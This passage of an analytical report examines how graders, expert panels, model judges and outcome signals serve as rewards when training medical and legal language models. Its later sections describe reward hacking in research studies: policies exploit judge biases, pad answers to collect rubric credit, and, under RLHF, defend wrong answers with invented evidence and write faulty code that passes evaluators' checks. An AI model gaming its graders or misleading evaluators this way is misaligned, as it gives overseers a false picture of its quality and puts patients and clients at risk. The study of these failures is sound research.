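*MedHELM* also tested BERTScore, which measures how similar the words of an answer are in meaning to those of a reference text. BERTScore's correlation with the clinicians was 0.44, slightly above the 0.43 between clinicians. This is a reason to doubt the argument, because by the same reasoning BERTScore could replace a clinician, although it makes no medical judgement.

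The average can also hide poor performance on hard cases. Suppose 800 of 1,000 criteria are easy to judge and 200 are hard:

| Who is compared | Agreement on easy criteria | Agreement on hard criteria | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two physicians | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| Judge and physician | 98% | 58% | 90% |

The overall figures are identical, but on the hard criteria the judge does little better than chance. Those criteria probably matter most in training. If all the answers in a group clearly meet a criterion, it adds the same number of points to each and doesn't affect their GRPO advantages. The ranking depends on criteria that only some answers meet, and these are more likely to include the borderline cases.

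Agreement between model judges and experts also varies by criterion. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria. Combining the judges into a jury improved agreement only a little. *AI Consilium* recommends checking a judge separately on each criterion, because a judge that rates completeness accurately may still misjudge safety.

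A consistent judge can also beat physicians in this test because their mistakes are random and its mistakes are not. In the earlier example, two physicians who each got 20% of balanced yes-or-no questions wrong agreed on 68% of them. A judge that is wrong 15% of the time, independently of the physicians, agrees with each of them more often:

0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.71

The judge is more accurate than either physician. But if it makes the same mistakes every time, asking it again won't correct them, whereas the majority verdict of five such physicians would be wrong only about 6% of the time. The policy could also learn to exploit the 15% of cases the judge gets wrong, while the physicians' random errors would mostly average out. The judge could therefore score higher in the comparison and still provide a worse reward than a changing group of physicians.

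A fairer test measures the judge and each physician against the same standard. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) did this for 50 HealthBench verdicts, each given independently by at least three physicians. Physicians scored 87.3% when each was compared with the others, while the model judges scored between 73.0% and 84.1% on the same test. The sample covers only 20 answers, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance, but the results don't support the claim that model judges have caught up with physicians.

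Developers also usually measure agreement on answers written before training. Scale AI compared its panel with experts on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and tested its candidate judges on an untrained policy. Neither test shows how a judge will grade answers from a policy that has learned what that judge rewards.

Even without such training, a judge can become less accurate as the answers improve. In a case Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's, presumably because the stronger model's mistakes were more convincing. A developer who checks the judge only at the start of training could miss this, so experts should also mark later answers.

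Training a model judge on physicians' verdicts can bring its verdicts closer to theirs. In *ClinConsensus*, this raised macro F1 from 0.782 to 0.844 against one group of experts and from 0.771 to 0.808 against the other. The test covered 82,500 verdicts on answers from 11 models that were not used in the judge's training, which makes it stronger than a test on familiar models. However, none of the 11 had been trained to score well with this judge, so the test doesn't show whether the agreement would hold for a model that had been.

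### How Harvey and Applied Compute chose a legal judge

Before training GLM-5.1 on Harvey's LAB benchmark, Harvey and Applied Compute tested several judges. They ran each judge three times on 50 tasks with more than 2,500 criteria, according to Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026).

The companies treated a verdict as correct when two of the candidates, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, agreed on it, which they did for more than 95% of the criteria. Harvey names the second model as Opus 4.8 in its own account. Neither company mentions lawyers checking the verdicts, although experts wrote LAB's criteria.

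GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each matched this standard on more than 97% of criteria, GPT-5 Nano on about 95%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 82%. The companies chose GPT-5 Mini, largely because of its cost. The original setup used Sonnet 4.6 and judged one criterion at a time. GPT-5 Mini was 40 times cheaper than that setup when it judged 16 criteria at once, and 100 times cheaper when it judged all of a task's criteria together. For the final evaluations, the companies had GPT-5 Mini judge four criteria at a time, and Applied Compute graded everything three times and averaged the results.

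The analysis gives good evidence that GPT-5 Mini can replace more expensive models, but not that it can replace lawyers. It also leaves out the most difficult verdicts, where the two leading models disagreed. If they disagreed on 5% of criteria, that would be two or three criteria per task. Under LAB's all-pass rule, any one of these could decide whether a document passes. A lawyer's opinion would also be most useful on these criteria.

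Small errors could matter for the rubric pass rate too. The test set had about 10,000 criteria, so a 3% error rate would mean about 300 wrong verdicts, and training raised the number of criteria met by about 600. If GPT-5 Mini made the same errors when grading the model before and after training, they would largely cancel out, but if it gave the trained model more false credits, part of the gain would not be real. The companies report only overall agreement, so we can't tell whether GPT-5 Mini leaned toward false credits as it did on Scale AI's medical criteria.

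The four best judges gave the same verdict in all three runs on at least 98.9% of criteria, which shows that these models apply the criteria consistently. Applied Compute takes this as a sign that few of LAB's criteria are ambiguous, but lawyers might still read them differently. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that rewriting rubrics to make them clearer, without using human verdicts, made model judges agree more with each other but no more with people.

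Lawyers could test the judge by marking the same 50 documents without seeing its verdicts. At three hours per document, that would take one lawyer 150 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. Adding a second lawyer would double the hours but would also show how often lawyers agree with each other on these criteria.

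## When experts agree and are wrong

Agreement between two experts makes an answer more likely to be right only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. In the earlier example, two physicians each got 20 of 100 balanced yes-or-no questions wrong. Their mistakes were fully independent, so only about four of their 68 shared answers were wrong.

Now suppose both physicians learned the same outdated rule, which gives the wrong answer to 10 of the 100 questions. Each also makes about ten independent mistakes on the other 90, so each still gets about 20 wrong. They now agree on about 82 questions, and kappa rises from 0.36 to 0.64. But about 11 of those 82 shared answers are wrong, so the error rate among the answers a developer would keep rises from 6% to 13.5%.

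### What averaging removes and what it leaves

When experts give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, the two kinds of error separate exactly. Bias is the gap between the experts' typical score and the right one. Variance measures how widely individual experts scatter around their typical score. If the scatter is independent, the average of n experts has this error:

expected squared error = bias² + variance / n

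Suppose a treatment plan deserves 4 out of 10, but physicians give it 6 on average because it follows a guideline they all learned, which later trials have discredited. Their scores have a standard deviation of 3, so the squared bias is 4 and the variance is 9.

| Physicians averaged | Squared bias | Variance / n | Expected squared error | Share due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 31% |
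| 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 57% |
| 10 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 82% |

Even a very large panel of these physicians can't get the error below 4. Comparing their scores doesn't reveal the bias either, because the expected squared difference between two physicians' scores for the same plan is twice the variance, or 18, whatever the bias is. A training session that cut the standard deviation from 3 to 1 would reduce the expected squared difference to 2 but leave the bias unchanged.

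A bias that raises every answer's score by the same amount doesn't affect GRPO, but one that favours a particular kind of answer does. Suppose a competing plan, based on the newer trials, deserves a score of 5 and typically gets it, while the older plan deserves 4 but typically gets 6. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a single physician will rank the older plan higher 59% of the time. Averaging the scores of more physicians makes this wrong ranking more consistent, raising the figure to 66% with three physicians and 77% with ten.

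### Where shared errors come from

| Source of the error | In medicine | In law |
|---|---|---|
| Common training | Physicians learn to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack | Lawyers learn one reading of a statute from the same cases |
| An outdated guideline | A panel applies a dose limit that a newer guideline has lowered | A reference answer applies a sentencing guideline that has since changed |
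| The same missing information | The case history omits a trip to a malaria region, so everyone diagnoses flu | The file omits an amendment, so everyone relies on the old clause |
| A taste for complete or confident answers | A long list of possible diagnoses beats one correct sentence | A confident memo beats one that admits the courts are divided |

In the 1980s, many physicians prescribed drugs to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack because they reasonably believed that these heartbeats could set off a fatal rhythm. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that patients who took two of the drugs died more often than patients who took a placebo. A grader built from cardiologists' opinions a few years before the trial would probably have rewarded a model for prescribing them.

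Reference answers that were correct when written can also go out of date. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *LegalEvolver*, a study of Chinese criminal cases, that the relevant legal provisions are numerous and often revised.

In HealthBench, experts disagreed more when context was missing. When all the experts fill a gap in the same way, the developer has no disagreement to investigate and is less likely to notice the missing fact. OpenAI's rule that experts should see only what the model sees makes the comparison fair, but it also means they all lack the same facts.

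Recruiting physicians who trained in different countries, or lawyers who represent opposing sides, should make the graders' errors less alike. But they still won't have facts that are missing from the file, and they may still tend to prefer thorough, confident answers, a preference that training can then magnify.

### Knee pain and the radiologists' scale

Radiologists usually grade knee arthritis on X-rays using the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from 1957 and is based on visible joint damage. Black patients in the United States tend to report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Some researchers suspected that the extra pain came from causes outside the knee, such as stress.

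In 2021, Pierson and colleagues published a test of another explanation. They trained an image model to predict the pain that patients reported instead of the grade that radiologists gave. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, they trained the model on 2,877 people and validated it on 1,295, all aged 45 to 79 with knee arthritis or a high risk of it. The philosophical paper *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses this work as a case study.

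According to National Academies slides on the study, adjusting for the radiologists' severity grade reduced the racial gap in pain by 9%, while adjusting for the model's severity score reduced it by 43%. The model's score accounted for 4.7 times as much of the gap as the radiologists' grade, with a wide confidence interval of 3.2 to 11.8. It also accounted for more of the pain gaps by income and education.

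Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, concludes that the standard grade may not capture features of the knee that cause pain. Better agreement among radiologists couldn't have fixed that, because two radiologists who gave every knee the same grade would have missed the same features, and any model trained to match them would have learned to do the same. This can affect treatment. The slides report that, among Black patients with severe pain, using the model's score would double the share of knees eligible for treatment.

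The radiologists were grading damage, not pain, and may have done that well, so the study doesn't show that they misread the X-rays. More than half of the racial gap also remained unexplained.

The slides go too far in arguing that if a knee image predicts pain, the pain must be in the knee. Dartmouth Health, an American hospital group, describes models that used X-rays from the same collection to predict, with surprising accuracy, whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Nothing in a knee joint determines that, so the models must have relied on incidental patterns in the data. The pain model may have used some of these too. Patients' reports are a useful check because they come from outside radiology, but a model can still learn the wrong thing from them. The pain model also did worse when Pierson and colleagues left Black, lower-income or less-educated patients out of the training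 data than when they trained it on the same number of more varied patients.

### When the Supreme Court overruled every appeals court

Lawyers can agree on the meaning of a statute for decades before a higher court rejects their reading. A US federal law bars certain people, including convicted felons and immigrants in the country illegally, from having guns. Appeals courts required prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew he had a gun, but not that he knew he belonged to a barred group. The Congressional Research Service's *What You Don't Know Can't Hurt You*, written before the Supreme Court considered the question, describes the appeals courts as consistent on this point.

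In June 2019, the Supreme Court rejected their reading by seven votes to two (Lee, *Opinion analysis*). Justice Alito (2019), dissenting in *Rehaif v. United States*, objected that every appeals court to address the question had adopted that reading, and that courts had used it in thousands of cases over more than 30 years.

Two lawyers writing reference answers on this point in the spring of 2019 would almost certainly have agreed, and by the end of June both answers would have been wrong. Neil Gorsuch had suggested a different reading before he joined the Court, as the Congressional Research Service noted, but a developer who asked a few lawyers only for their conclusions would probably not have heard about it.

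This is a weaker test of expert agreement than the knee study, because a Supreme Court ruling is another judgement by lawyers. It prevails because of the Court's authority, rather than because the justices measured something the appeals courts had missed. The Court reasoned that a defendant's status separates innocent from wrongful conduct under this law, but two justices dissented.

It isn't clear that the earlier lawyers were mistaken. Someone who shares Hart's view of unsettled cases could say that the Court made a new choice, while someone who shares Dworkin's could say that the old reading had always been wrong. A lawyer who used the old reading to predict appeals court decisions had been right for 30 years. The case shows that experts can agree unanimously on a reference answer that is still a poor guide to what courts will decide next.

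### Rewarding what happened instead

A developer can try to avoid errors that experts share by rewarding the policy for matching a later event, such as a biopsy result, a diagnosis or a court's decision. Experts then don't grade the answers, but some of these outcomes still depend on expert judgment, since a physician makes the diagnosis and a judge makes the decision.

Rewards based on outcomes can be slow to arrive, and a reward for predicting five-year survival can take five years. *FutureWorld* (2026), a system for training models to forecast world events, stores each prediction, adds the reward once the outcome is known, and then updates the policy. If the policy has kept training in the meantime, it may no longer write answers like the stored ones. Using old patient records avoids the wait, but the policy then learns from past medical practice.

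Many cases have no recorded outcome. Suppose 1,000 patients have a lump, and physicians send the 200 most worrying cases for biopsy, which finds 100 cancers. Another 20 cancers are among the 800 untested patients. If the developer counts all 800 as healthy, the reward again includes the physicians' shared error, because the policy is rewarded for missing the same 20 cancers they missed. Dropping the 800 avoids the false labels, but the policy then gets no practice on patients whose lumps look less worrying.

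Treatment decisions have a similar problem, because records show only what happened under the treatment a patient received. In law, the disputes that reach a judgment instead of settling are often those both sides thought they could win, so they are a poor sample of the questions clients ask.

Luck also affects outcomes. Suppose one treatment saves 90% of patients and another saves 80%. A reward for survival credits the better choice 90% of the time and the worse one 80% of the time, so J is 0.1, compared with 0.6 for a physician who is wrong 20% of the time. If the policy recommends each treatment equally often, the earlier formula gives a kappa of about 0.02. Training on survival would then need about 50 times as many scored answers as training with an error-free grader, while training with the physician would need 2.8 times as many.

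The best argument for using patient outcomes is that luck averages out over enough patients, unlike a bias that experts share. But training on the same records again doesn't remove the effect of luck, just as it doesn't correct wrong reference answers, so the developer needs records from more patients.

### Medical models trained on outcomes

The clearest results so far come from prediction. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) used GRPO to train the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on hospital notes. They split each patient's notes at a random time. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used the earlier notes to write questions about the rest of the stay, such as whether the patient would need a ventilator, and the later notes to answer them. This produced 6,900 questions from 702 hospital stays.

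The policy had to output a probability, and the reward was the logarithmic score of that probability. The question fixed the event in advance, so the policy couldn't get a good score by choosing an answer certain to be wrong and giving it a probability near zero.

| Measure | Before training | After training | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.199 | 0.145 | 0.146 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.040 | 0.042 |
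| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a case in which the event happened than to one in which it didn't. The improvement is substantial, but the starting point was low. Giving every question a probability of 24.8% would also have produced a Brier score of 0.200. The 500 test questions probably came from only about 50 hospital stays, so the tiny lead over GPT-5 is weak evidence of a real difference. The researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs and used its software for the training.

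Many of the outcomes are themselves clinicians' decisions, such as whether a patient will receive a blood transfusion. If the hospital's physicians all gave transfusions too readily, the policy would earn a reward for predicting that they would do so. This problem affects questions about death or the result of a bacterial culture much less.

The same company had already trained models on general forecasting questions. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, describe the outcomes as very noisy and delayed, but their small model matched or beat OpenAI's o1 on accuracy. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, report a 27% better Brier score for Qwen3-32B.

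In *Reinforcement Learning over Patient Trajectories for Clinical Reasoning in EHR Foundation Models*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found smaller gains from training on real outcomes. They used a model with only 9 million parameters that continues a patient's record as a sequence of coded events. They rewarded it when the future it simulated correctly showed whether the patient would return to hospital within 30 days. Training with a relative of GRPO raised AUROC from 0.739 to 0.752, while an ordinary classifier built on the same model reached 0.749.

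Xiao and colleagues dropped patients from training if their records ended too early to show the outcome. They also ignored simulated futures that stopped before the 30 days were up. When they scored those futures as wrong, AUROC fell to 0.720, below its starting value, so developers can't safely treat an unknown outcome as a failure.

Survival data need similar care because many patients are still alive when a study ends. *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) uses a separate survival reward for these patients when training a liver cancer model. If doctors last saw a patient alive at 20 months, a prediction of 15 months loses some reward, but any prediction of 20 months or more gets the full reward. This avoids penalizing predictions that could be correct, but it also means that predictions of 25 and 200 months earn the same reward. For treatment recommendations, the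 same project rewards consistency with guidelines, so that part of the training still depends on professional consensus.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) comes closer to rewarding treatment choices by their results. The reward is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies, with no other rewards. But the researchers use it to train a separate model that chooses among proposed treatments, not the language model that proposes them.

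None of these projects shows that rewarding a language model for patients' outcomes during training improves its medical advice. A policy can get better at predicting which patients will die without learning how to prevent those deaths.

### Legal models trained on court decisions

Legal projects have mostly used Chinese criminal judgments, which give a definite answer for each case. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to search legal sources and predict the statutory articles, charges and prison term that the court chose. The overall score below averages accuracy and F1 over those three tasks on two test collections.

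| Training | Overall score |
|---|---|
| None | 43.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 58.5 |
| Followed by GRPO with court outcomes as the reward | 59.9 |
| With an added rubric for the model's search queries | 61.5 |

The 1.4-point gain from ordinary GRPO understates how much court outcomes contributed, because Yang and colleagues also used them to select the examples for supervised fine-tuning. Even the best model predicted the exact prison term in only 22% to 26% of cases. Judges have some discretion over sentences, and the case description may omit facts that influenced the sentence.

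*JPO* (2026) also reports gains from reinforcement learning on Chinese criminal judgments, but its model did worse when it had to work out which of several defendants had done what. The project didn't test civil cases or other countries' law.

These rewards teach a policy to predict court decisions, which helps a lawyer estimate a client's chances, but they don't measure whether those decisions were right. If judges give one group of defendants longer sentences for the same conduct, the policy gets a higher reward for predicting longer sentences for that group. The case descriptions in such collections also usually come from the judgments, so the court has already decided which facts matter, whereas a lawyer advising a new client has to decide that herself.

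### Testing for shared error

Before training, developers can check agreement with only a set of cases and a few experts. To check validity, they also need evidence that doesn't depend on those experts' opinions. They can give the experts cases with known outcomes, hide the outcomes, and count how often the experts agree on a wrong answer.

The two physicians with the outdated rule agreed on 82 of 100 questions. If their errors were independent, that much agreement would mean each was wrong about 10% of the time and both were wrong on only about one question. Checking their answers against reliable outcomes would show that both were wrong on about 11, which is strong evidence of a shared error.

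In medicine, known outcomes can come from biopsies, scans or trials. In law, lawyers can answer questions from pending cases, and the developer can compare their answers with the later rulings. This tests only their predictions, not the quality of a contract memo.

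## Training toward whatever graders consistently reward

Training changes the answers that a grader scores. If the grader consistently rewards a pattern by mistake, and the policy can produce that pattern, training makes it more common.

### How a rare style takes over

Suppose half of a policy's answers to medical questions are correct and 48% are wrong in ordinary ways. The other 2% are also wrong, but they are long, confident and full of plausible detail. A judge credits 90% of the correct answers, 10% of the ordinary wrong ones and 95% of the long, confident wrong ones.

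Before training, this judge looks accurate. It gives the right verdict on 88% of answers, and its discrimination, J, is about 0.77. A developer who had physicians check 100 verdicts would see only about two answers in the misleading style.

In a simple model of training, each kind of answer gains or loses ground according to how often the judge credits it:

share after training is proportional to starting share × e^(credit rate × T)

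T is the amount of training. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how fast the policy moves along this path, but not the path itself.

| T | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Wrong in the style | Average reward | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 48% | 2% | 0.52 | 88% |
| 5 | 94% | 2% | 5% | 0.89 | 86% |
| 20 | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.90 | 82% |
| 60 | 55% | 0% | 45% | 0.92 | 52% |
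| 100 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.94 | 17% |

Training helps a lot at first because it removes the ordinary mistakes. The misleading style then slowly replaces the correct answers, because graders give it credit slightly more often than they do correct answers. The average reward never falls, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the model was steadily improving.

Random errors don't have this effect. A judge that credited 90% of correct answers and 13.4% of wrong ones, regardless of their style, would have the same J before training, but no kind of wrong answer would be credited more often than correct answers.

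The style can sometimes spread with a credit rate below 95%. When the policy never gets a case right, answers in that style are compared only with other wrong answers, so a rate of 30% would be enough.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues planted patterns like this in a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker credited any answer containing the word "python", the policy ended up solving 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When it credited any answer that opened with "Certainly", the success rate levelled off at 64.3%. The policy didn't exploit a pattern that earned credit only half the time. The damage depended on how much extra credit the pattern earned and how often the policy already produced it.

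Policies also learn to exploit weaknesses that nobody planted. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, the judge tended to credit phrases that only introduce reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

### Scale AI's training runs

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also measured how false credit grows during training on medical and science questions. Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each subject once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). The reference panel of three stronger models graded the same answers, but its grades did not affect the reward.

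Every 25 training steps, the researchers took 300 test questions and picked out the criteria that the training judge credited now but hadn't credited at the previous check. They then calculated how much of this new credit the panel rejected:

share of false new credit = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
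| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These shares are probably underestimates, because a credit counts as false only if all three panel models reject it. But part of the rise under the weak judge could have come from the policy running out of real improvements, which would leave mostly false credits among the new ones.

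The policy's answers did get worse late in training, though. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. Scale AI says it lost a quarter of its gain, but by the published scores it lost about a fifth. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 31.6%. By this measure, even the weak judge left the policy better than before training, but more than half of the training with it brought no further improvement.

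Larger policies, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem. Under the weak judge, the share of new credit that was false again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The two judges had seemed similar before training. When Scale AI compared them with medical experts' verdicts on other models' answers, the macro F1 was 76.3 for GPT-4o-mini and 80.2 for GPT-OSS-120B. In training, however, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B. A developer who accepted the four-point gap to save money on a judge would have badly underestimated the increase in false credits.

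### What the judges credited by mistake

Scale AI collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs. GPT-5.4 described why the judge had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types. The study's examples are abstract, so the examples here are invented and concern a user who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood pressure pill.

| Type of mistake | Share | Criterion | What the credited answer contains |
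|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and harm the kidneys | A warning about blood pressure only |
| Treating something implied as if the answer stated it | 34.6% | Asks which pill the user takes | A remark that the risk depends on the pill |
| Accepting something related but different | 29.4% | Recommends paracetamol instead | A recommendation of naproxen, which carries similar risks |

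The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training and was nearly the same for both judges. The stronger judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often, so a developer who switches to it still needs to check for all three.

Fan and Yoon (2026) give a real example of the second type in *MetaRubric*. A patient asked how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion required the answer to ask where the patient lived. The model wrote only that guidelines differ between regions, without asking for the location or giving a schedule, and the judge still marked the criterion as met.

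Fan and Yoon also tested how often this happens. They took 1,000 answers from training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied a chosen criterion, leaving the generic remarks. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before the deletion, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini still credited 69.8%. GPT-5.5 may have left enough of the required content in some answers for them to deserve credit, but that probably can't explain rates this high.

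### Better rubric scores, worse answers

A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared answers from the untrained model and the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they judged without them.

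Without the rubrics, the panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Scale AI suggests this happens because rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for containing a fact, a warning or a feature of style, and only 8.6% was for being accurate or leaving something out. An expert can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but not every way in which an answer might mislead.

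The policy's behaviour fits this explanation. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. It met 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, while its score on the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, which are among the easiest things to add to an answer.

The evidence for this cause is only correlational, and Scale AI didn't test it by changing the balance of the rubrics. Answers that met more of the inclusion criteria contained more false claims, but the share of their claims that were false was no higher. The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it wrote more.

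The comparison without rubrics wasn't neutral about length either. Judges were instructed to rate conciseness separately and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they probably strengthened the preference for the untrained model.

The size of the reversal also varied with the questions. On HealthBench conversations, where neither comparison ended in a tie, the panel without rubrics preferred the untrained model only 57% of the time. The training rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection of model-generated rubrics. HealthBench's physicians put more weight (22.5%) on avoiding faults, so the 90% figure doesn't describe every rubric that experts write. No human experts compared the trained and untrained answers, and Scale AI ran each training setup only once.

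### Cheap points can replace the important one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated the medical experiment with another model, Qwen3-4B, and three training runs. On HealthBench, coverage, the score on each conversation's own rubric, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness, the score on the physicians' consensus criteria (which the researchers kept out of training), fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A model judge scored both.

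When one user in the study wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained policy replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One of the criteria required the answer not to bury the advice to seek care.

The researchers attribute the loss to scoring answers with a weighted sum, which lets a policy that misses the key decision make up the points on easier criteria. To test this, they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer changed it. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the reward.

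Any developer with a rubric and a judge could check this in an afternoon by deleting the advice to call an ambulance from a response and scoring it again. If the score barely changes, the rubric isn't ready for training.

Length alone doesn't explain the loss. Limiting the length of the answers made them 42% shorter, but appropriateness stayed at 27.1. The problem doesn't affect every subject, though. In creative writing, judges without a rubric strongly preferred the trained model.

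### Biases planted on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's biases, so it is hard to tell when a policy starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding known biases to the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B with an ordinary model judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself and a particular layout.

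They planted one feature per run, on either general instruction-following tasks or HealthBench. The table gives the training step at which exploitation began. They counted it as having begun once the bonus was noticeably raising scores and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

| Planted preference | Instruction following | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 116 | 91 |
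| Phrases of blessing | Never | 68 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |
| Layout | 301 | Never |

"Never" means only that exploitation didn't begin before the run ended. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy rarely produced those features on those tasks and needed more time to find them. That matches the worked example, in which a style that starts with a smaller share takes longer to spread.

The policy exploited a feature sooner when, early in training, it tended to appear in good answers. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so the ordinary part of the reward initially discouraged it. This is a problem for medicine, because length, confidence and technical detail often accompany good answers.

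The model was late to start exploiting the bias toward self-praise, but its HealthBench score still fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1 after. When it was trained without a planted bias, its score rose to 47.4. The bonus for self-praise was large, however, and a real judge's preference for it may be much weaker. When the researchers varied the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0, features that were less common in good answers still took longer to exploit.

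### Human graders

People can also reward answers for being convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences as the reward. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. Training made the models better at convincing these evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming problems.

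Without being told to deceive anyone, the models learned to defend wrong answers on the reading task with selective or invented evidence. On the programming task, they learned to write faulty code that still passed the simple tests the evaluators tried.

The evaluators weren't physicians or lawyers judging work in their own field, so the size of the effect may not carry over to expert graders. Experts would recognise some mistakes that a layperson would miss. But a lawyer with ten minutes to review a long memo can't check every citation, and a policy could learn which ones lawyers tend to skip. Scale AI, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* and Wang and colleagues all relied mainly on model judges to measure quality after training, so their results don't show how often physicians or lawyers would approve the trained policies' mistakes.

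If physicians tend to approve confident answers, a judge that imitates them well will apply the same tendency to every answer it grades.

Agreement between the experts wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Suppose two physicians grade independently, each with the same credit rates as the judge in the worked example. Before training, they agree on about 82% of answers. At T = 100, when 86% of the answers are wrong in the misleading style, they agree on about 89%, because both approve nearly everything. Their kappa falls, but it would also fall if nearly all the answers had become correct.

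### Stronger judges and checks for evidence

Using a stronger judge is the simplest remedy and has the clearest effect on false credit. In Scale AI's runs, it also reduced the decline in overall quality on the seven-point scale, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The remaining decline suggests a problem with the rubrics, which a better judge would apply more faithfully but not fix.

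Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric method is meant to make the judge stricter about what an answer contains. For each criterion, the judge gives three scores between 0 and 1: whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three. In the stent case, the answer didn't include a question about where the patient lived, so a low content score would keep the credit low even if the judge still scored the criterion as satisfied.

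With Qwen3-4B, the full MetaRubric method scored 13.0 on the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard, and ordinary GRPO scored 10.6. Without the evidence checks, MetaRubric scored 1.2 points lower. However, Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the division by the standard deviation, scored 13.3 without any of MetaRubric's additions. Each result comes from one training run, so the benefit of the checks on this test is uncertain. The same judge also gives all three scores, so an answer that misleads it about one may mislead it about the others.

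### Penalties for errors

If rubrics give too much credit for including material, experts can add criteria that subtract points for false statements, needless tests or padding. In the HealthBench comparison, where rubrics contain more of these penalties, judgments made with and without rubrics conflicted less. But the same policy answered both sets of questions, so this doesn't show that training with more penalties would have prevented the decline.

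*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested penalties more directly. Its method groups the criteria and gives each group a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels all the group's credit. Under this method, adding a needless high-risk test now lowered the score by 5.8 points in the editing test. Removing the clauses from training lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, a drop about the size of the variation between runs.

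An answer can easily offset an ordinary deduction, as answer B did in the chest-pain example by adding advice about aspirin. Penalties also work only for faults that someone anticipated and the judge can recognise. A model judge that can't identify the correct dose on its own can't penalise a wrong one unless the rubric gives the correct dose.

### Criteria that must hold together

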